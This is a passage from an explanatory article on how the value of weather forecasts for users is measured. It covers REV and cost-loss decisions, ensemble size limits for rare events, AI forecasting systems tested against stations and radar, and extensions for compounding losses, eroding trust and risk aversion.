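SEDI is useful for checking whether a system gets worse at telling events from non-events at higher thresholds, but it cannot replace REV for someone deciding whether to act on the warnings.

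In ECMWF's four-day forecasts, SEDI fell as events became rarer, and it fell faster above the 95th percentile, especially for temperature. Between 2002 and 2013, SEDI improved more for the 98th percentile than for the 50th or 80th. Magnusson and colleagues measured this improvement against forecasts from ERA-Interim to separate better forecasting from weather that was easier to predict. ERA-Interim is an older reanalysis that used the same model version throughout.

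They also scored the ERA-Interim reanalysis against the stations, treating it as a forecast with zero lead time. It was no better than a four-day HRES forecast for temperature above the 98th percentile, and about as good as a three-day forecast for wind. ERA-Interim's grid spacing was about 80 km, much coarser than ERA5's, so the gap is probably smaller today. Even so, a reanalysis can differ from local measurements by as much as a forecast several days old, and a test that treats the reanalysis as the truth hides that difference.

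### Why the test stopped at the 98th percentile

Magnusson and colleagues acknowledge that weather at the 98th percentile is not severe. The threshold is exceeded on one day in 50, whereas they put the return period of high-impact events at more than ten years. In November, the wind threshold is only about 8–10 m/s over most of Europe. They stopped at the 98th percentile because higher thresholds left too few events for robust results.

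Even with many stations, few events exceed the highest thresholds. With one value a day, 1,600 stations produce about 1.2 million values in two years. About 23,000 of these would be above the 98th percentile, but only about 117 would be above the 99.99th, and a few heatwaves or storms could account for most of those. The thresholds would also be unreliable, because thirty Julys contain only about 930 daily values.

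For events with return periods of several years, Magnusson and colleagues recommend studying each case separately. Their example is Christian, a storm that hit the countries around the North Sea in October 2013. A forecast made two and a half days ahead put the storm's centre slightly too far west, which produced false alarms on the western side and misses on the eastern side.

Case studies can reveal a model's recurring faults, such as failing to trap cold air over snow, but they cannot be used to calculate its REV because they cover only storms that happened and so omit false alarms. For very rare events, researchers therefore have to combine case studies with REVs for more common events and judge how far the results apply to the rare ones.

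### When no ensemble member predicts the event

Even when stations record enough events, the ensemble may be too small to distinguish between low probabilities. Suppose the true chance of very heavy rain is 1% on some days and 0.1% on others. With 50 independent members, no member predicts it on about 61% of the first kind of day and 95% of the second. The raw probability is 0 on all of these days, so a user with C/L = 0.005, who should protect on the first kind of day but not on the second, cannot use it to tell which kind of day it is.

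In *On the ROC area of ensemble forecasts for rare events* (2021), a preprint later published after peer review, Ben Bouallègue and Richardson studied the consequences for rain above 50 mm in 24 hours. They compared ECMWF's 50-member ensemble with rain gauges around the world from September 2019 to August 2020. The base rate was about 1%. Most of their tests used forecasts for five days ahead.

On a ROC plot, the last point before "always protect" comes from acting when at least one of the 50 ensemble members predicts the event, a probability of 2% or more. Ben Bouallègue and Richardson estimate that about half of the ROC curve is missing beyond this point for a nearly calibrated ensemble of M members and an event with a base rate of 1/M, which is 2% for 50 members.

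The tests measured the area under the ROC curve in two ways. The first joins the available points with straight lines and measures how well the issued probabilities separate events from non-events. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen event had a higher forecast probability than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counting as half. The second fits a smooth curve through the points and extends it to where there are none. This estimates how well the forecasts might separate events from non-events if the ensemble could express finer probabilities.

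Five experiments separated real improvements in forecasting from changes in how the probabilities were expressed.

| Comparison | Gain in straight-line area | Gain in smooth-curve area | Effect on REV |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day ahead against five | 4.8% | 4.2% | Higher for nearly all users |
| Local rain variation added, against raw forecasts | 4.5% | None | Higher at C/L of 0.02 or less |
| Two local variations per member, against raw forecasts | 7.9% | None | One more cautious option for users |
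| 50 original members against 10 | 7.4% | 1.5% | Higher, mostly at low C/L |
| "No member" cases split, against raw forecasts | Reaches about the smooth-curve value | Almost none | Higher below C/L = 0.02 |

The first experiment shows the effect of a genuine improvement in the forecast. A one-day forecast contains more information than a five-day one, so both areas grow and the REV curve rises almost everywhere.

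In the second, Ben Bouallègue and Richardson allowed for the difference between rainfall at a gauge and the average over a grid cell. They added a random amount to each member's rainfall, drawn from a distribution that depended only on how much rain that member predicted. More members then exceeded 50 mm. The random amounts added no information about the weather on a particular day, but they increased the straight-line area nearly as much as shortening the lead time from five days to one. Users with C/L of 0.02 or less gained because some days that previously had the same probability now had different ones.

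In the third experiment, drawing two random amounts for each member produced 100 values instead of 50. The lowest nonzero probability fell from 2% to 1%, which added one point to the ROC curve. The area under the smooth curve did not change because the extra values came from the same forecasts.

The fourth experiment kept the number of possible probabilities the same but changed the amount of original information. It compared a ten-member ensemble, with five random amounts per member, to a 50-member ensemble with one per member. The larger ensemble was better on both measures, and users with low cost/loss ratios gained most. More members therefore help both by providing finer probabilities and by sampling the possible weather more fully.

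Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, show another effect of having few members. They drew the truth and the members from the same distribution, so the forecasts were perfectly reliable by design. With 11 members, events still happened less often than the high probabilities implied and more often than the low ones did. The effect was much weaker with 250 members. A user who treats a small ensemble's 0% as no risk can therefore lose money even if the model has no fault.

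AI can produce extra ensemble members with little computing, but more members do not guarantee good probabilities for extremes. In *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting*, Fahad and Singh (2026) used an AI system to expand four-member physics-based forecasts of weekly rain and temperature to 90 members. This improved a standard error score, but the members were still too similar. Beyond the first week, the ensemble's probabilities of exceeding high rainfall thresholds were little better than climatology. The users in the third experiment face a similar limit, because finer steps help only if the underlying forecast can separate dangerous days from ordinary ones.

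### Splitting the zero category

In the fifth experiment, Ben Bouallègue and Richardson looked for extra information in the forecasts where no member exceeded 50 mm. An ensemble averaging 15 mm is closer to that threshold than one averaging 1 mm. They split these forecasts into 14 groups by the ensemble's average rainfall, with boundaries from 0.1 to 15 mm, and ranked wetter groups higher. All 14 groups still ranked below forecasts where at least one member exceeded 50 mm.

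An invented example shows how this restores value. Out of 100,000 occasions, 1,000 have the event.

| Forecast | Occasions | Events | Share with the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one member has the event | 6,000 | 750 | 12.5% |
| No member, high ensemble average | 4,000 | 60 | 1.5% |
| No member, low ensemble average | 90,000 | 190 | 0.2% |

For a user who has only the member count, acting on the first row is the most cautious choice short of always protecting. At C/L = 0.005, this gives an REV of 0.44, and acting on the first two rows raises it to 0.53. At C/L = 0.01, adding the second row raises REV only from 0.70 to 0.72. A user with C/L = 0.05 would lose value by acting on the second row, because only 1.5% of those warnings would be correct.

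In the real forecasts, the REV curves also differed only below C/L = 0.02. After the split, the straight-line area was very close to the smooth-curve estimate for the original forecasts. Much of the apparent potential could therefore be achieved without a larger ensemble.

The size of the gain in REV is less certain, because the test used one threshold and one base rate for both wet and dry regions. The ensemble average partly reflects which places are wet, so the gain might be smaller against a local baseline.

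Ben Bouallègue and Richardson also tested rain above the local 99th percentile. Ranking days by the ensemble average alone gave a larger straight-line ROC area than ranking them by the raw probabilities, but it did not benefit any user on the REV plot. A larger ROC area can therefore come from ranking many low-risk days better, while the warnings most users would act on get worse.

For heat at the 99.99th percentile, splitting the zero category (cases where no ensemble member forecasts the event) would matter mainly to users with C/L of 0.01 to 0.02. Even they would benefit from acting on a group of these cases only if the event happens in more than 1–2% of them, which is most likely when the ensemble's members are too similar.

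### An AI system on a grid and at weather stations

*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* tests the ensemble version of Aardvark Weather on 337 forecasts from 2018, first against ERA5 on a 1.5° grid and then against station measurements. The events are again values above the local 90th percentile or below the 10th. The table gives the highest face-value REV on each curve at the stations.

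| Station event | Lead time | Single forecast | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusually high or low temperature | 1 day | 0.47 | 0.68–0.71 |
| Unusually high or low temperature | 10 days | 0.04–0.05 | 0.26–0.27 |
| Strong wind | 1 day | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Strong wind | 7 days | No value | No value |
| Very light wind | 1 day | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Very light wind | 5 days | No value | No value |

For temperature, the ensemble still outperformed the single forecast when tested against station measurements. Its peak values at ten days were somewhat below the gridded average of 0.32 for six weather variables. Wind was much harder to forecast. For strong wind one day ahead, the ensemble had value only at cost/loss ratios from 0.04 to 0.25, while the gridded curves were positive from about 0.01 to 0.89. Hills, buildings and trees affect wind at a station in ways that a grid cell more than 100 km wide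 cannot represent.

Comparing the two sets of results does not isolate the effect of the ground truth. The researchers trained one version of the system for the grid and separate versions for temperature and wind at stations. The gridded average also includes air pressure and weather higher in the atmosphere, which the station test does not cover. The station ensemble used a retrained final stage to turn grid values into station values, while the single forecast used the original one, so some of the ensemble's lead may come from retraining.

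For high temperatures at about 60 West African stations, the ensemble's peak REV was 0.37 one day ahead and 0.29 at five days, against 0.06 and 0.03 for the single forecast. The ensemble retained value even in a region with few stations. However, all the forecasts were for 00 UTC, around midnight in West Africa, so the results give little evidence of its value for warning of dangerous afternoon heat there.

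### Heavy rain measured by radar

Radar can observe the small, intense storms that pass between rain gauges and disappear in a coarse analysis. *MW-Nowcast* uses radar both to make its forecasts and to check them, on squares 256 km wide with a resolution of 2 km. The researchers used 4,000 test sequences each from the United States, Europe and China, all later than the training data. They calculated potential REV for rain above 16 and 32 mm per hour, at lead times of two, four and six hours.

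MW-Nowcast generally had substantially higher REV than three other methods at both thresholds and all three lead times. In the United States, its REV was still positive over a broad range of cost/loss ratios at four and six hours, when the others were close to zero. One of the other methods was NowcastNet, an earlier AI system designed for forecasts up to three hours ahead, which the researchers retrained for six.

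Its curves show how far ahead value lasts, but warnings can have positive value without being accurate. The researchers also measured hits as a share of all hits, misses and false alarms, allowing position errors of a few kilometres. For US rain above 32 mm per hour, this share was 0.214 at two hours and 0.055 at six, compared with 0.144 and 0.016 for NowcastNet. If a system issued as many warnings as there were events, a share of 0.055 would mean that only about 10% of its warnings were correct, so they would have value only for users with C/L below about 0.10. Issuing warnings only when more ensemble members agree might help users with higher ratios.

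Each ensemble had only four members, so the lowest probability above zero was 25%. The limit that affected users with C/L below 0.02 in the 50-member ensemble therefore affects users with C/L below about 0.25 here. Nearly all the ratios reported for severe weather fall in this range. Adding members, or ranking the cases in which no member predicts heavy rain, could raise the curves for these users.

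The choice of test cases, however, could make REV higher than it would be in everyday use. The US and European sequences came from times and places with reported severe weather, and the Chinese ones had strong radar echoes in every forecast hour. This selection provides many events but leaves out most of the quiet days on which a system might give a false alarm. The results therefore apply to storms that forecasters already expect or can see developing.

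Radar is not a fully independent reference either. It measures the strength of echoes, which the researchers converted to rain rates with a fixed formula. Under that formula, measuring an echo as 2 decibels too strong turns 32 mm per hour into about 44. The European and Chinese data also use the strongest echo at any height, which may not match the rain reaching the ground. MW-Nowcast learned from the same kind of radar data, so it can reproduce such errors without penalty, much as an AI system trained on ERA5 can when scored against ERA5. Rain gauges under the same storms would be a more independent check.

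## Studies of real decisions and their costs

Comparing forecasts with thermometer or radar measurements makes the weather in an REV test more realistic, but the user is still hypothetical. This user knows C and L, prevents the whole loss by protecting, and responds to the tenth false alarm as readily as to the first. Real users differ from this one in ways that can change both how valuable a forecast is and which forecast system is the best choice.

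### Overtime for a snow crew

Grumm, in *Using Ensemble Prediction Systems for Decision Support Activities*, describes a case from central Pennsylvania in December 2008. An institution faced a forecast of 7.5–12.5 cm of overnight snow. If snow blocked its roads and car parks, it would have to close, which would cost more than $1 million. Protecting against this would cost $3,000–4,000 in overtime. Its C/L was therefore about 0.004, lower than any of the ratios Richardson lists.

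Only about 2.5 cm fell, and the forecaster felt he had failed. Grumm argues that the forecast was still good for this user. He puts the chance of more than 7.5 cm at about 40%, assuming all the precipitation fell as snow. A 40% chance of losing $1 million is an average loss of $400,000, and preventing one closure would pay for 250 nights of wasted overtime.

A user like this needs forecasts that distinguish between very low probabilities. The US ensemble in Grumm's example had 21 members, so its lowest probability above zero was 4.8%, about 12 times the institution's C/L. Even when no member predicted heavy snow, the real chance could have been high enough to justify the overtime.

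The institution's best policy without a forecast depends on how often heavy snow falls. If it falls on three of 90 winter nights, overtime every night would cost $360,000 a winter and three closures would cost $3 million, so the climatological policy is always to protect. A forecast would then save money by showing when the crew can stay at home. For an event at the 99.99th percentile, the base rate would be one-fortieth of this user's C/L, and the policy would be never to protect.

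Official warnings often use much higher decision thresholds. Grumm writes that the US National Weather Service expects about 50% of its winter watches and 80% of its warnings to come true. An institution that waited for an 80% chance would have been unprotected when the forecast gave 40%. *Flexible forecast value metric suitable for a wide range of decisions* (Laugesen, Thyer and colleagues, 2023) reports that water agencies in Australia's Murray–Darling Basin also apply fixed probability thresholds to river forecasts. Each fixed threshold suits only a narrow range of cost/loss ratios, so many users may gain much less than potential REV implies.

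### Protection that prevents part of the loss

Clearing snow may prevent the whole loss by keeping an institution open, but cooling centres cannot prevent every death in a heatwave. The user bears the unavoidable part of the loss with or without protection, so the relevant ratio is the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents, not by the total loss. If protection costs 5 and prevents 40 of a loss of 100, the ratio is 5/40, or 0.125, instead of 5/100, or 0.05. The table shows the effect with a hit rate of 0.6 and four false alarms per event.

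| | Protection prevents all 100 | Protection prevents 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| Members needed to justify protecting, out of 50 | 3 | 7 |
| Saving per event compared with never protecting | 37 | 1 |
| REV | 0.39 | 0.03 |

The same warnings go from useful to almost worthless. The user could recover some value by acting only on higher probabilities, which would reduce false alarms. Estimates of the cost-loss ratio (C/L) that use total damage are too low whenever protection is incomplete, so they make frequent warnings look better than they are. Even a large error of this kind matters little in the snow case, because the ratio would still be 0.008 if overtime prevented only half the loss from a closure.

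### Acting early or waiting

In the cost-loss model, each user has one chance to act, at one cost. But a military base preparing for a hurricane can move through several levels of readiness, from securing buildings to evacuating people. *What's an accurate hurricane forecast worth?* (Calvo, 2026) describes a study, led by the statistician Sneh Gulati and the meteorologist Buck Sampson, that estimated the value of forecasts for such bases. The study included evacuation costs, the long-term consequences of forecast errors, and injuries, which were valued at an average of $133,066 each. Estimated savings ranged from about $200,000 per storm at smaller bases to more than $70 million at larger ones.

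A simple example shows why the option of waiting matters. Suppose the loss is 100, and full protection costs 5 three days ahead but 15 one day ahead, because the work has to be rushed. If waiting brought no new information, the user should act three days ahead whenever the probability exceeded 5%. If the one-day forecast were perfect, waiting would cost 15 only when the event was really coming, or 15p on average. Acting early would then be cheaper only if

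5 < 15p, that is, if p > 1/3.

The best early threshold for a real forecast lies between 5% and 33%, depending on how much the forecast will improve over the next two days. An REV curve for three-day forecasts leaves out the choice between acting early and waiting for a better forecast, so it can make early action look more attractive than it is.

Changing costs also make it harder to compare REVs at different lead times. Suppose the three-day forecast has a hit rate of 0.6 and four false alarms per event, and the one-day forecast has a hit rate of 0.8 and two false alarms per event. Their REVs are 0.39 and 0.45, but they save almost the same amount, 37 and 38 per event. The REVs differ more because REV divides a forecast's savings by those of a perfect forecast, which saves less when protection costs more.

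### Several misses in a row

REV assigns the same loss to every miss. Olivetti, Messori and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes*, a World Bank working paper, that this is unrealistic when extremes follow one another closely. Damage can then grow faster than the number of events, and repeated forecast failures make it worse by leaving infrastructure overwhelmed.

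Their framework adds one penalty for consecutive misses and another, representing declining trust, for consecutive false alarms. World Bank's *README* (2026), a guide to the study's code, lists geometric penalties with factors of two and four, and milder linear ones. The framework also accounts for the price of the forecast, which ordinary REV omits.

Suppose a geometric penalty makes each consecutive miss cost twice as much as the one before. With L = 100, four separate misses cost 400, but four in a row cost 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500. Two systems with the same hit rate and false alarm rate can therefore have very different values if one concentrates its misses in a single heatwave.

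The theoretical part of the study may understate this effect. If an error has the same chance p on each of n occasions, independently of the others, the expected number of runs of exactly k errors is approximately

(n − k + 1)(1 − p)²pᵏ.

With two forecasts a day and a 4% chance of a miss each time, two misses in a row would happen about once a year and three in a row about once every 23 years if misses were independent. Real misses are likely to cluster because hot spells last for days and successive forecasts can share the same error.

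The practical part of the study uses real sequences of forecasts to compare ECMWF's physics-based HRES with its AI system, AIFS. It takes single forecasts made five days ahead, over about a year from March 2024, and checks them against ERA5 at 00 and 12 UTC. Events are temperatures and wind speeds above the 90th percentile, and the researchers repeated the analysis at the 95th. A news summary, Devdiscourse's *AI and Traditional Forecasts Deliver Different Economic Benefits, Study Finds*, lists six Southern European cities and six in what it calls South Asia, including Bangkok and Hanoi.

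The better system depended on the user as well as the city. *Reproducibility package for Assessing The Real-World Economic Value Of Weather Forecasts* (Olivetti, Messori and colleagues, 2026) reports that in some Southern European cities HRES caught more extremes, so it was better when protection was cheap relative to the loss, while AIFS gave fewer false alarms and was better when protection cost more. For temperature, Devdiscourse reports that AIFS often had more value in cities such as Bangkok and Mumbai, and HRES in places such as Rome and Athens. Wind forecasts generally had less value, and sometimes almost none when the penalties for repeated errors rose quickly.

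An invented example shows how this ranking can differ from one based on accuracy. Suppose HRES correctly warns of ten more events than AIFS but gives 40 more false alarms. It makes 30 more errors, so a score that counts correct forecasts ranks AIFS higher. But HRES prevents ten more losses at the cost of acting on 50 more warnings, which benefits any user with C/L below 10/50, or 0.2. If compounding doubled the average loss from those ten events, this limit would rise to 0.4. A penalty for false alarms would lower it.

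The rankings for individual cities are weak evidence about which system to buy. One year gives roughly 73 values above the 90th percentile in each city, many of them from the same spells of weather. Because both systems issue single forecasts, a user could also change the balance of hits and false alarms by acting at a slightly lower or higher forecast temperature. AI systems commonly train on ERA5, so scoring forecasts against it may favour AIFS.

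The results also do not transfer directly to the 99.99th percentile. At the 90th, the base rate is about 0.1, so without a forecast, users with cost-loss ratios below that would always protect, whereas for much rarer events the same users would never protect. Long runs of separate disasters would also be less common, although one long heatwave could still produce several misses in a row.

### When people stop responding

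The World Bank study adds a penalty for false alarms to the user's expense. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, instead model people who stop acting on warnings. They estimate the cost of responding (C) for Aesop's villagers at $60, for six people's time, and the loss (L) at $600, for three sheep. With C/L = 0.1, the villagers should have tolerated nine false alarms for every real wolf, but they gave up after two or three.

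If a fixed share q of users responds to every warning, REV for a rare event is multiplied by q. For example, an REV of 0.39 falls to about 0.19 when half the users respond. The best decision threshold changes only if the number of false alarms affects q.

Roulston and Smith first assume that forecast probabilities are reliable and evenly spread between 0 and 1, and that q equals the decision threshold. If forecasters warn whenever the probability exceeds 20%, for example, 20% of users respond. With c for C/L and w for the decision threshold, the average expense divided by L is

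1/2 + cw(1 − w) − w(1 − w²)/2.

When c is very small, this is lowest at w = 1/√3, or about 58%. The table gives the results for C = 10 and L = 100.

| Warning policy | Share of users who respond | Average expense |
|---|---|---|
| No warnings | – | 50 |
| Warn above 10% | 10% | 46 |
| Warn above 59% | 59% | 33 |
| Warn above 10%, with full trust | 100% | 9.5 |

Raising the threshold from 10% to 59% saves 13 per occasion, but lost trust still removes more than half the value the forecasts would have with full compliance. Roulston and Smith note that the UK Met Office used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. That is far too high under the standard cost-loss model, but distrust of false alarms could justify it.

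This version describes an event that happens half the time. For rarer events, Roulston and Smith made high forecast probabilities less common and set the share of users who respond equal to wᵏ, where a larger k means less tolerance of false alarms. Raising the threshold helped most when high probabilities were fairly common and users were only moderately intolerant. At C/L = 0.01, it could then cut expense by more than half. When high probabilities were rare and users were very intolerant, raising the threshold saved less than 5%, because users responded only to near-certain forecasts, which hardly ever occurred.

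The assumed link between false alarms and trust is the weak point, and Roulston and Smith describe it as poorly understood. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note on warnings, distinguishes between one false alarm and many. People who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond no less to the next warning. But Mackie also reports that warnings trigger early action less effectively for hazards with a high share of false alarms.

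For very rare events, how much trust false alarms destroy depends on whether people react to the share of warnings that are false or to how often false alarms come. With a hit rate of 0.6 and four false alarms per event, 87% of warnings are false. At the 99.99th percentile, though, false alarms come only once every 1.7 years on average. Roulston and Smith's model depends on the share, so it would predict a serious loss of trust. If people mainly remember recent disruption, the loss could be much smaller. Explaining each false alarm could also preserve value without changing the forecast.

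### Users who fear large losses

Stephenson's result on the worst months showed that a cautious user may prefer more warnings than the policy with the lowest average expense. To represent such caution, Laugesen and colleagues measure outcomes by their utility instead of in money:

utility = −(1/A) exp(−AE),

where E is the financial outcome, negative for an expense, and A measures risk aversion. When A is close to zero, the user cares only about average expense. A larger A makes each additional loss hurt more than the last.

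Comparing the utility of paying C with the average utility of risking L gives a new rule. The user should protect when

p > [exp(AC) − 1] / [exp(AL) − 1].

With L = 1 and C = 0.05, the four levels of risk aversion in the study give the following decision thresholds.

| Risk aversion, A | Decision threshold | Members needed, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (neutral) | 5% | 3 |
| 0.3 (minor) | 4.3% | 3 |
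| 1 (moderate) | 3.0% | 2 |
| 5 (high) | 0.2% | 1 |

Minor caution hardly matters here, because thresholds of 4.3% and 5% lead to the same decisions with a 50-member ensemble. A highly cautious user with C/L = 0.05 behaves like the snow-clearing institution.

### Relative utility value

Laugesen and colleagues built these preferences into a broader measure, relative utility value (RUV). It has the same form as REV:

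RUV = (U_reference − U_forecast) / (U_reference − U_perfect),

where each U is the average utility of the outcomes when the user relies on that source of information. A score of 0 still matches the reference and 1 still matches perfect information. The analyst chooses the damage caused by each level of weather, the user's attitude to risk, the possible actions and the reference. RUV equals REV when there is a single damage threshold, the user is risk-neutral, the forecast is converted to yes or no, the reference is the event's long-run frequency, and protection can avoid the whole loss.

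The most important change is that users can decide how much to spend. In the study's model, each dollar spent prevents up to 1/α dollars of damage, where α is the equivalent of C/L. A risk-neutral user should keep spending as long as the probability that damage will exceed the amount already covered is greater than α. This amounts to a series of yes/no cost-loss decisions, one for each level of damage. That explains why Laugesen and colleagues found that setting the decision threshold to α gave almost the same value as calculating the best spending in full, except for risk-averse users.

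The researchers tested RUV on forecasts of river flow at Biggara, on the Murray River in Australia. The forecasts had 100 members, ran for 30 days, and started on the first of each month from 1991 to 2012. They compared a yes/no decision about high flow, a decision with five flow categories, and one that could respond to any flow. In the first week, peak RUV was above 0.8 for all three. In later weeks, it was close to 0.7 for the yes/no decision, 0.6 for the five-category decision, and 0.5 for the decision that could respond to any flow.

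Whether the forecasts were worth using could depend on the type of decision. In the second week, forecasts had negative value for the yes/no decision when α was above 0.6, but positive value for the other two. A user who can adjust spending gradually would therefore be wrong to reject the forecasts because of a yes/no test. Such values of α are much higher than those reported for severe weather, so this difference matters more for routine water management than for emergency protection.

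Risk aversion had little effect on the yes/no decision when the threshold was 32 cubic metres per second, which the river exceeds 10% of the time. It began to matter above about 70, or the top 2% of flows. The assumed damage curve explains much of this difference. On that curve, a flow of 32 causes about 2% of the maximum damage and a flow of 70 causes about 19%. Even a cautious user has little reason to fear a very small loss. For the largest losses, cautious users gained more from the forecasts than risk-neutral users did.

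The evidence comes from one place and 264 forecast starts. For users with high α, forecasts for weeks three and four unexpectedly had more value than those for week two. RUV also needs a damage curve and a level of risk aversion, which few users can state with confidence. It does not predict what people will do, and Laugesen and colleagues acknowledge a large body of evidence that expected utility theory describes individual choices poorly.

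In another extension, *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) measures whether the costs users expect from a forecast match what they actually pay. Suppose a forecast gives a 2% chance of an event that happens 4% of the time. A user with C/L = 0.05 is right not to protect at either probability, so the error does not affect REV. But with L = 100, the user expects to lose 2 per occasion and actually loses 4 on average. Someone setting a disaster budget would need to know about this difference.

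### The case for the simple model

Palmer and Richardson defend the cost-loss model as a deliberate idealisation, meant for discussing the value of forecasts without the practical details of each decision. A forecasting centre serves thousands of users and cannot build a damage curve for each, but it can show how forecast quality affects users across the whole range of cost/loss ratios.

That defence works well for some comparisons. If system A catches more events than system B and gives fewer false alarms, A is better for every user in the cost-loss model who would act on its warnings, whenever L exceeds C. This remains true if users fear large losses, or if protection is partial but the loss avoided still exceeds the cost. Distrust of false alarms would increase A's advantage. Compounding losses could reverse the ranking, because they depend on the order of the misses as well as their number.

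When one system has more hits and the other has fewer false alarms, users need a realistic cost-loss ratio, based on the loss they can avoid, to know which side of the point where the value curves cross they are on. A rough estimate may be enough. If the curves cross at a ratio of 0.2, the snow-clearing institution can be wrong about its costs by a factor of ten and still choose the right system.

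The defence is weaker when REV is used to forecast savings. To illustrate ECMWF's progress, Palmer and Richardson suppose that perfect forecasts would save the European economy €100 billion. Doubling a skill score from 0.1 to 0.2 would then raise the saving from €10 billion to €20 billion. They present this as an idealised calculation, and it depends on users being spread across all cost/loss ratios and thresholds as the score assumes. Wilks found that a different mix of users can change the average considerably. The real saving would also depend on how many people receive the forecasts, trust them and can still act in time.
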